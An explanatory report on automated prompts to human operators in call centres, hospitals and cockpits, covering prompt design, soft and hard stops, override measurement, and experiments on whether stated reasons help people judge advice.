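# Automated guidance for human operators: showing the reason for a prompt and letting people decline it

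## What a prompt to a human operator contains

Automated guidance is software that recommends actions to people while they work. Call centres use it to suggest what a worker should say next, hospitals use it to warn clinicians about prescriptions, and airliners use it to tell pilots to climb or descend. The operator is the person who receives the guidance and acts on it. The message is called a prompt, which here does not mean text typed into a language model. In most of these systems the operator makes the final decision, so the prompt's designer has to allow for the operator disagreeing with it.

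In an invented example, a customer rings a call centre about a charge on her bill and asks for a refund. Software is transcribing the call, and when the word "refund" appears in the transcript, a panel opens on the worker's screen with the instruction "Offer 20% off the next three bills." A smaller line underneath reads "Customer asked for a refund. Policy: offer a discount first." The worker can make the offer, close the panel, or refund the charge anyway. This is an ordinary use of such software, which the industry calls "agent assist" (the "agent" is the human worker). *What is agent assist?* (Hu and Downie, 2024), a page published by IBM, lists suggesting discounts to keep customers among the software's uses.

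### The parts of a prompt

The refund prompt has five parts. The trigger is the event that made the prompt appear, in this case a word in the transcript. The recommendation is the discount. The stated reason can give the facts behind the prompt, the rule or evidence that the software applied to those facts, or both. In this prompt, it gives a fact and a rule. The severity is how much it matters that the operator complies, which a designer might show with a colour or a word such as "warning". The last part is the responses available to the operator.

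Most of these parts appear in a medical technical standard, *CDS Hooks*, from the health data standards body HL7. It specifies how a hospital's electronic record system requests advice from outside clinical decision support (CDS) software. A "hook", which is a set point in the clinician's work such as signing an order, triggers the request, and the advice comes back as a "card". HL7 requires every card to have a one-sentence summary of under 140 characters, a severity level (info, warning or critical) and a named source. Further detail is optional, and the record system may hide it behind a link when the card is not urgent. The source field identifies the organisation or data set behind the advice, and HL7 tells developers not to use the field's link for case-specific information. A card can therefore meet the standard without explaining to the clinician why it appeared for this patient.

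The wording of the recommendation also matters, especially when the operator has little time. TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to change or hold vertical speed, when another aircraft comes too close. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's booklet on the system, one advisory used the spoken phrase "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust". The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but in several encounters the pilot increased it and brought the two aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 of the software replaced the phrase with "Level Off, Level Off". Levelling off is a stronger manoeuvre than the situation strictly required, but the designers accepted this to make the meaning plain.

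### A call-centre product: Webex

In March 2025, Cisco previewed suggested responses for Webex Contact Center, its customer-service platform (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It now calls the feature Real-time Assist. According to Cisco's guide for workers, the worker opens the assistant and clicks "Get Assistance" to start receiving suggestions, which then continue as the conversation goes on. Each suggestion appears beside the customer's most recent question, which gives the worker some idea of what triggered it. A "Source" button opens the material behind the suggestion, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons let the worker rate it. On a voice call, the worker puts the advice into their own words; in a chat, they copy the text or edit it first. Cisco tells workers to check every suggestion before using it. A worker who dismisses the first notification can still ask for help later in the call. The guide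 describes no severity level and no menu of reasons for declining.

Some suggestions are actions, such as opening a case or booking an appointment. Cisco's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions* describes two modes, which the employer's administrator chooses between. In "moderated" mode, the software fills in the details, which the worker can change and must approve. In "unmoderated" mode, the software acts without approval and notifies the worker. For example, it may update a customer's contact details after the customer has confirmed them aloud. The worker can't decline an action in this mode and can only correct the result.

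The Source button shows an extract from the company's knowledge base, the articles and policies the software draws on. These are only part of what shapes a suggestion. In its guide for administrators, Cisco advises employers to write 10 to 15 rules for the assistant, in the tone they would use to coach a new employee. One of its sample rules is to block a compromised card as soon as fraud is suspected. In its description of the Source button, Cisco does not say that workers can see these rules. If the refund prompt ran on such a system, the worker might see the refund policy but not the manager's instruction to try a discount first, which would be the real reason for the prompt.

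### Time, stakes and expertise

Evidence about prompts comes from kinds of work that differ in the operator's time, training and consequences of error, so applying a result from one to another needs some argument. A clinical alert usually reaches a qualified professional who has time to think or ring a pharmacist and may know things about the patient that the record lacks. A mistake can injure that patient. A TCAS resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. The pilot has trained for it (ICAO, the international aviation body, has set performance-based objectives for that training) and should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A mistake can destroy two aircraft. A call-centre worker has perhaps a few seconds before the silence becomes awkward and may be in their first week; Cisco markets its assistant partly as a mentor for new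 staff. A mistake there usually loses money or a customer.

### Declining a prompt

Dismissing a prompt means closing it without acting on it, while overriding it means deciding against the recommendation and taking a different action. For example, a worker who closes the discount panel because it is covering the customer's address has dismissed it. If the worker instead reads the panel, decides the customer deserves a refund and issues one, that is an override.

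Software often records considered refusals and reflex clicks in the same way. Under HL7's standard, the record system can report a card as "overridden" when the clinician closes it, whether or not the clinician gave a reason, so a count of overrides may mix the two. The system sends no report about a card that nobody touched. HL7 lets a service supply a list of override reasons, such as "Patient refused", and recommends that the record system offer the list when a clinician dismisses a card. Clinicians may also add a free-text comment.

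How hard it is to decline depends on the kind of stop. A soft stop interrupts the operator but lets them proceed. A hard stop blocks the action until the operator meets a condition or someone else approves. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter definition of a hard stop, in which the user either cannot take the action at all or needs a third party to override the block. In the refund case, a soft stop would be a panel the worker must close before issuing the refund, and a hard stop would be a disabled refund button that only a supervisor can enable.

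Authors do not use "soft stop" and "hard stop" consistently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that questions orders for scans, a soft stop requires the physician to give a reason, and an alert that needs only an acknowledgement is "passive". *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, which would include a compulsory yes-or-no box. That box would not be a hard stop under Powers and colleagues' definition, because the prescriber can answer it and continue. A reader comparing two trials of "hard stops" therefore has to check what each system prevented.

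A prompt can be severe and still leave the decision with the operator. Early drafts of HL7's standard conflated severity with blocking by naming a severity level "hard-stop", which HL7 renamed "critical" in version 1.0. A TCAS advisory is about as urgent as a prompt can be, yet the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow it immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Blocking also carries risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a case in which an alert close to a hard stop delayed patients' treatment by clinically important amounts.

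### Four outcomes

A prompt may be right or wrong, and the operator may follow it or override it.

| | Operator follows the prompt | Operator overrides the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt is right** | Right advice followed: appropriate reliance | Right advice overridden: underreliance |
| **Prompt is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: overreliance | Wrong advice overridden: appropriate reliance |

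If the charge on the customer's bill was correct and a discount would satisfy her, the prompt is right, and a worker who refunds her anyway has relied on it too little. If the company charged her twice, the prompt is wrong, and a worker who talks her into a discount has relied on it too much.

Employers and vendors often track a simpler measure, the adherence rate, which is the share of prompts that operators follow, whether or not the prompts are right. It is a poor guide to how many mistakes operators make. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are right. One worker follows those 90 and overrides the other 10, for an adherence rate of 90% and no mistakes. A second worker also follows 90 prompts but chooses the 10 to override at random. On average, that worker overrides 9 right prompts and follows 9 wrong ones, making 18 mistakes. A third follows all 100 prompts, for an adherence rate of 100% and 10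 mistakes. The first two workers have the same adherence rate, and the third has a higher one than either. If the software got worse and only 60 of 100 prompts were right, the third worker's rate would stay at 100% while the mistakes rose to 40.

Low adherence is just as hard to interpret. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The clinicians could have been careless or the alerts irrelevant, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. Similarly, Webex's reports give employers the adoption rate, handling times and customer satisfaction, and the session logs record which calls workers marked down, but none of these measures establishes whether a given suggestion was correct.

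Establishing whether a prompt was right may be harder in a call centre than in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets tasks with known answers. The discount could be right by the company's target for keeping customers but wrong by what the company owes this customer, so someone has to choose the standard before anyone can fill in the table. The outcomes in the four cells also differ in how much harm they do, so a count of mistakes is at best a rough measure of harm.

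A worker who had already decided to offer a discount, and then sees a prompt recommending one, is counted under "right advice followed" without having relied on the prompt. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems and found that about half now try to separate such cases from real reliance. The method is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments included this two-step design. Work on a live call leaves no record of what the worker would have done unprompted, so adherence figures from workplaces usually can't show whether workers relied on the prompt. A weakness of the laboratory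 results is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices rather than people who do the task for a living.

The same review separates reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can measure by recording whether the operator accepts or rejects each piece of advice. Trust and reliance don't always match. A worker who thinks the discount prompts are foolish may read them out all day because a supervisor watches the adoption rate. Another may rate the software highly because it tends to agree with her, and may miss its errors for the same reason. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A finding that explanations raised trust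 therefore doesn't establish whether people catch more of the system's mistakes.

That leaves three questions to check against the evidence. The first is whether telling operators why a prompt appeared helps them tell right advice from wrong, or only makes them readier to follow both. The second is which instruction an operator should follow when instructions conflict, and who should have decided that in advance. The worker's supervisor may have said that morning to refund any disputed charge, and HL7 acknowledges that several services may respond to the same event in a hospital but leaves implementers to work out the consequences. The third is how easy it should be to decline a prompt, and whether asking operators to explain why they declined improves their decisions or just teaches them to click the first reason on the list.

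## Why a stated reason should help, and when it should not

### MYCIN and the WHY command

The idea that advisory software should explain itself goes back to MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it applied rules collected from specialists. It questioned a physician about a patient with an infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. At any question, the physician could type WHY instead of answering.

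*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and then gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains why the category matters. A second command, HOW, shows how MYCIN established a fact. For the result of a laboratory stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the physician answered. A physician who had entered the wrong result could find the mistake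 this way.

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, the programming language he was using. The group then saw that an English translation would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis later extended the command to show the whole chain of reasoning and renamed it WHY. The chapter also credits a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a kidney failure program at MIT and wanted such programs to identify the facts and steps they had used so that an expert could correct them. The MYCIN group shared that aim but also wanted experts to accept the advice, and its chapter lists acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of an explanation.

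MYCIN's situation was easier than that of most prompts, because the physician had chosen to consult it and saw a reason only on request, whereas the refund panel in the call-centre example appears in the middle of a conversation. But although MYCIN could display a rule, it had no record of why the rule was true, which the chapter calls "support knowledge". *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an analysis of MYCIN's rules, explains that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because the expert can reason about its justification. For example, a worker can more easily see that the discount-first policy doesn't fit a customer whom the company charged twice if the worker knows that the policy exists to keep customers who are thinking of leaving.

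### Evidence that people want reasons

The usual evidence for explanations in this period is a survey by Teach and Shortliffe (1981), *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. They asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible capabilities of a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions received the highest average rating, 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and never making a treatment error averaged −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

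The sample was not very representative. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a sample of Stanford's medical faculty and affiliated doctors, of whom 41% replied. A larger problem for this report is that the survey asked what physicians wanted from a system and did not test whether explanations improved their decisions. Teach and Shortliffe also recommended that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, but a persuasive reason makes things worse if the advice is wrong.

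Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed people three kinds of reason. A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion, which for the refund prompt might be "Customer said 'refund'; discount-first rule applied." A justification gives the grounds for those steps, such as "Most customers who take this discount stay for another year." A strategy describes the general approach to the problem, such as "The assistant looks for a way to keep the customer before it considers a refund." *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) warns that strategic explanations may contain too much detail to use comfortably, citing NEOMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for teaching.

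In Ye and Johnson's laboratory study, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification was the type that changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the result to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, however, it is hard to tell whether greater acceptance is an improvement. The 2019 review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* notes that explanations can convince people to adopt a system's recommendations without leaving them satisfied with their own decisions.

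### What the operator needs to know about the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, offer a better starting point because they ask whether trust matches what the system can do. They distinguish three kinds of information that people base trust on. Performance is what the system does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it to achieve. In the refund case, performance would be the record of past discount prompts, process would be the software's search for the word "refund", and purpose might be to reduce the number of refunds. A worker who knows this purpose has reason to be cautious when a customer disputes a charge, even if the prompts have a good record overall.

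Lee and See also distinguish poor calibration, where trust is higher or lower than the system's capability warrants, from poor resolution, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Suppose the discount prompts are right 95% of the time when a customer wants to cancel and 50% of the time when a customer disputes a charge. A worker who trusts every prompt equally, at a moderate level, may have about the right level of trust on average but will follow too many prompts in disputes and reject too many in cancellations.

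A published success rate can correct an operator's average level of trust in the prompts. To improve resolution, the operator needs information that distinguishes one case from another, which a stated reason might supply.

### When overriding beats following

We can work out how good an operator's judgement has to be from the four outcomes of following or overriding a prompt. Let p be the share of prompts that are right, a the chance that the operator overrides a right prompt, and b the chance that the operator overrides a wrong one. An operator who overrides a wrong prompt may still choose a wrong action, so let r be the chance that they choose the right one. Assume that each case has only one right action, so overriding a right prompt is always a mistake.

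The operator acts correctly by following a right prompt, which happens in p(1 − a) of cases, or by successfully overriding a wrong one, which happens in (1 − p)br of cases. Therefore:

accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)br

An operator who follows every prompt has an accuracy of p. Compared with that, overriding loses pa and gains (1 − p)br, so it is better than always following only if:

br / a > p / (1 − p)

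The right-hand side is the odds that a prompt is right. If 90% of prompts are right, the odds are 9 to 1, and the operator must be more than nine times as likely to successfully override a wrong prompt as to override a right one. The table assumes that p is 0.9 and r is 1.

| Operator | Right prompts overridden (a) | Wrong prompts overridden (b) | br/a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0% | 0% | – | 90.0% |
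| Some judgement | 5% | 30% | 6 | 88.5% |
| Better judgement | 2% | 60% | 30 | 94.2% |
| Some judgement, overrides less | 1% | 6% | 6 | 89.7% |

The operator in the second row can partly tell wrong prompts from right ones, and is six times as likely to override a wrong prompt as a right one. Yet in 1,000 prompts, this operator corrects 30 wrong ones and rejects 45 right ones, and would have done better to follow them all. The operator in the third row corrects 60 wrong prompts and rejects 18 right ones. A reason that moved someone from the second row to the third would help by raising b and lowering a.

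The last row shows what happens if a reason is merely persuasive, so that the operator in the second row overrides only a fifth as many prompts, whether right or wrong. Accuracy rises from 88.5% to 89.7%, although the operator is no better at telling right advice from wrong and now follows 94% of the wrong prompts instead of 70%. Persuasion alone can bring this operator closer to the software's own 90%, but not past it. An experiment in which explanations raise accuracy therefore also needs a comparison with the software's accuracy alone.

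The value of r depends on the operator's skill, and a reason for the prompt may do little to change it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from software that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the software is right. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the software, Avery reaches 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%, though neither accepts a wrong answer from it. A new call-centre worker may be in Blake's position, able to see that a discount won't settle a duplicate charge but unsure how to reverse the charge. The worker may need a procedure or a supervisor more than an explanation of the discount.

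These sums count every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic. Let C₁ be the cost of overriding a right prompt and C₂ the cost of failing to correct a wrong one. Overriding is then cheaper on average than always following if:

br / a > [p / (1 − p)] × (C₁ / C₂)

If failing to correct a wrong prompt does ten times as much harm as overriding a right one, the threshold in the example falls from 9 to 0.9, and the operator in the second row should keep overriding. If overriding a right prompt does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90, and even the operator in the third row should follow every prompt. Collision-avoidance advisories are closer to the second case, since they are usually right and wrongly rejecting one could be catastrophic. This gives some support to the rule that pilots must almost always follow them.

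### Why dismissing most prompts can be reasonable

In the example above, most prompts were right. For warnings about rare problems, most prompts can be wrong even when the software is quite good at detecting the problem. Suppose a prescribing alert looks for a problem that occurs in 1% of prescriptions. It detects 90% of those problems and gives a false alarm on 5% of prescriptions without one. In 10,000 prescriptions:

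- 100 have the problem, and the software correctly warns about 90 of them.
- 9,900 do not have the problem, and the software wrongly warns about 495 of them.

The clinician sees 585 alerts, of which 90, or about 15%, are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because far more prescriptions need no alert than need one.

Clinicians who dismiss all 585 alerts unread would make the right decision in about 85% of the cases that triggered an alert. Dismissing prompts unread after receiving many irrelevant ones is called alert fatigue. Here it makes fewer mistakes than obeying every alert, but it misses 90 real problems. Because there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, dismissing every alert does less harm than obeying every alert only if missing a real problem is less than 5.5 times as harmful as needlessly changing a prescription. That ratio of harms may be much higher than 5.5 for a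 dangerous drug interaction, and lower for a reminder about a minor duplication.

Clinicians would do better than either policy by reading the alerts and sorting them, but at ten seconds each, reading 585 alerts takes about 98 minutes, or 65 seconds for every real problem among them. A short reason at the top of each alert could reduce this time by letting the clinician see immediately when the alert doesn't apply. Changing the trigger might help more. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 495, and nearly half the alerts would be right.

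Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of "appropriate reliance" because it judges a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not have known. In their example, two loan applications have identical details and receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to call following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer to ask whether the person followed the advice when the software was more likely than the person to be right. The outcome-based definition is still useful for counting errors over many cases, but it is a poor basis for blaming an operator for a single error.

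### Whether the reason makes checking easier

A stated reason helps an operator tell right prompts from wrong ones only if it makes that judgement easier. Fok and Weld treat this as the main test, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their usual example is adapted from experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues on the effort of checking. A program reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

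Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the person knows that this route fails but not whether another exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to the recommended exit helps little, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would work. A comparable call-centre prompt would show how a discount, a partial refund and a full refund would each affect the customer, which would leave the worker less to work out than an argument for the discount alone.

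Many explanations of AI advice aim instead to describe how the software reached its answer. For example, software that classifies film reviews may highlight the words that most influenced it. Fok and Weld show a review in which the highlighted words praise the special effects, but the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. The software wrongly calls the review positive, and the highlights make this look reasonable. In terms of the inequality, a plausible reason for a wrong prompt keeps b low. Software also sometimes gives a bad reason for a right answer, which leads the operator to reject good advice and raises a.

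Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the recommendation in five of these, and in all five the person and software together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the recommendation and the software's confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. The evidence would be more convincing if someone classified the explanations before running the experiments.

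Whether a worker should check a prompt also depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that 10% of discount prompts are wrong, that each wrong discount costs the company £6 in repeat calls and corrections, and that a worker's time costs 30p a minute. A check that catches and corrects every wrong prompt saves an average of 60p per prompt, so it is worth up to two minutes of the worker's time. A five-minute call to the billing department would cost more than it saves, but spending 20 seconds reading the relevant line of the bill would be worthwhile. A reason that shows that line on the screen therefore makes checking worthwhile for a worker who would otherwise have to call billing.

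But if the software improves until only 1% of prompts are wrong, the same check saves only 6p, which is worth 12 seconds of the worker's time. A 20-second check then costs more than it saves, so a worker who stops checking very reliable software may be behaving sensibly. The company then has to either accept that the worker will miss most of the remaining errors or find another way to catch them. A collision-avoidance advisory leaves the pilot almost no time for checking. Showing a reason on the screen could do harm by delaying the response, so the explanation belongs in training or in a review after the flight.

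### Facts that the software lacked

A reason can help even when the operator can't verify the whole recommendation. It lists the facts the software used, so the operator may notice that one is missing or out of date. For example, an alert might warn that a new drug interacts with another on the patient's medication list. If the alert names the other drug, a clinician who knows the patient stopped taking it last week can override the alert at once. With only "Severe interaction" to go on, the clinician first has to find out which drug caused the alert.

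This is close to what Gorry wanted in 1973, and it is probably the most practical argument for stating reasons to skilled workers. Fok and Weld describe similar knowledge in experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The camera shows no reason for its setting, but the photographers know enough about how it works to recognise that the exposure tends to be wrong for such scenes. A less experienced user might need a message that the setting is based on a scene of average brightness.

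For the refund prompt, the line "Customer asked for a refund. Policy: offer a discount first" does little to help the worker judge whether to offer the discount, because both statements can be true when the discount is wrong. A more useful line would be "One charge of £40 found on the March bill; no duplicate." The worker can compare this with the bill and with what the customer is saying. If the customer explains that the second charge went to another account, the worker knows that the software didn't check that account.

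### Reasons written by a language model

MYCIN displayed the rule it was applying, so its reasons could be incomplete, but they did describe what the program was doing. A language model, the text-generating software behind many newer assistants, can recommend a discount and then write a sensible justification for it, but nothing ensures that the justification matches what led to the recommendation. This is the main objection to relying on reasons from such systems.

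Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, separates three qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the model's answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Sun warns that such explanations may give people unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails. Fluent, plausible reasons could therefore have the effect shown in the last row of the earlier table, where the operator overrides less often without judging any better.

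It is hard to measure reliably how often this happens. Several metrics for faithfulness exist, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing whether they are reliable for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before giving its answer. If a vendor claims that 90% of its assistant's reasons are faithful, a buyer should ask which metric the vendor used and whether anyone has validated it for that kind of explanation. The buyer should also ask whether the reasons are useful, since a perfectly faithful description of a model's calculations could be far too long for a worker to read.

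Fok and Weld reply to the objection by arguing that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than whether the person can check the answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and work out an argument for it afterwards, and the argument can still be sound. Similarly, if the assistant cites two £40 charges on the March bill, the worker can look at the bill. Two charges on the bill are evidence of a duplicate whether or not they influenced the model. If the model invented them, a worker who checks the bill will find that out.

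This reply is fairly convincing for reasons that cite specific facts, but checking those facts doesn't reveal what the reason omits. Suppose the discount prompt appears because of a manager's instruction to avoid refunds this month, but the stated reason is the customer's three years of loyal custom. The worker can confirm the three years and still not know why the prompt appeared. The reply is weaker still for a reason such as "This customer seems likely to accept", because the worker has nothing to look up.

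Faithfulness also matters more over many decisions than over one. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can and can't do. A worker who sees the true trigger for a hundred prompts may learn that the software reacts to the word "refund" even when a customer says "I don't want a refund". If the model writes a new, plausible justification each time, the worker may never notice the pattern. A supervisor investigating a run of bad prompts would also learn more from a log of the triggers and rules the software applied than from the model's account of them.

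## Experiments on showing the reason

If the previous section is right, a stated reason improves decisions when it helps operators check the advice, and otherwise mostly changes how often they accept it. To test this, an experimenter has to give people the same advice with and without a reason, know which advice is wrong, and count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Several well-known experiments don't meet these requirements, usually because the advice concerned questions with no correct answer or because the experimenters mainly measured trust.

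### Empty reasons

The worry that people will accept any reason, even an empty one, goes back to an experiment at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people at a university library in New York just before they started copying and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, and a third group heard "because I'm in a rush". Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The counts below are calculated from their published proportions.

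| | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| **Empty reason** | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| **Real reason** | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, without attending to its content. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. They took this as a sign that people had begun to think about the request.

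The famous part of this result rests on a difference of five people, between 9 out of 15 and 14 out of 15. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which is only just over two standard errors from zero in an experiment that allowed many possible comparisons. The post also gives examples of writers who leave out the results for large favours and present "because" as a magic word.

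Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), used the same set-up with different reasons and did not reproduce the pattern. In one of her studies, with 82 people, people complied less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Both are reasons, so people must have paid some attention to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous, and it leaves open whether a busy operator would be mindful.

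In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother in a mock nutrition app. In the scenario, she wanted to lose weight and preferred to avoid salad as long as this didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanation. Ten saw an empty ("placebic") explanation that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The other ten were told that the app had based the calories and nutritional values on the mother's details, and saw how certain the system was.

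Median trust ratings were similar for the empty and real explanations, and nearly all were higher than those from people who saw no explanation. None of the ten people without an explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten in each of the other groups.

With groups this small, luck could explain a good deal. If the empty explanation had no effect, all four people who chose salad would still end up in one of the two groups of ten about 9% of the time. The evidence that some explanation works better than none is a little stronger. If the two explained groups are combined, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the study can't establish that an empty reason works as well as a real one. The four people in the real-explanation group who chose the salad said they did so because of the system's high certainty, so the certainty figure may have influenced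 them more than the reason did. Eiband and colleagues also deliberately made the salad a debatable choice, so choosing it can't be counted as overreliance.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments on explanations include a group that sees an empty explanation, one that gives no real reason. An experiment that compares a real explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being offered an explanation at all.

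Two other experiments found that a poor reason can lower acceptance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether a song had been a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction. Some also saw a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. People shown this explanation were less likely to follow the AI than people shown none. Participants generally tended to stay with their own intuition. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested software that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to people, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy, even though they had seen how often it was right.

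So an empty reason may make people somewhat more likely to comply when they don't care enough to examine it, and a strange one may make them less likely to. Neither effect helps people catch errors, because the reason is the same whether the prompt is right or wrong. In the earlier refund example, "Our system has identified this as the best offer" would be an empty reason. Adding it might raise or lower the company's adoption rate, but the worker would learn nothing new about the charge on the customer's bill.

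### Explaining why the system makes mistakes

A designer can also explain the system in general, including its weak points, instead of explaining each piece of advice. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies of this kind with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003). The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

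The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was in fact reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more. This helps when the aid is reliable, because people who abandon good software after one visible mistake lose the benefit of its right answers. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation also increased reliance when the trust was unwarranted.

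The result makes sense given Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution. Telling a student that "the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people" (an invented example) changes how the student feels about the aid's errors in general, but it improves resolution only if the student then looks for shadows on each slide. Similarly, a call-centre worker who learns that the refund software sometimes mishears amounts of money may well forgive the next bad prompt. If the panel instead displayed the amount the software heard on this call, the worker could compare it with what the customer said.

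### Explaining a prediction

By about 2020, researchers had developed many techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data rather than follow rules written by experts. In 2021, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested whether one of the best of these techniques improved people's decisions (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Half predicted whether people in US census data had high or low incomes, and the other half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years.

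Each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. A third of them worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing a few facts about the case that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the other details were. The AI was right in about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases.

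On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people who worked alone, but adding the explanation made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation helped significantly. In both tasks people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors. The explanation had no significant effect on that ability or on how often they followed the AI overall. Only 14 of the 200 people who received AI advice were more accurate than the AI itself. Ten of these were judging reoffending without an explanation and three were judging it with one. These small numbers are no evidence that explanations helped people outperform the AI.

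Alufaisan and colleagues point out that their experiment would have been misleading without the group that saw only the AI's prediction. On the income task, people who saw explanations did much better than people working alone, so it would have been natural to credit the explanations for a benefit that came from the prediction.

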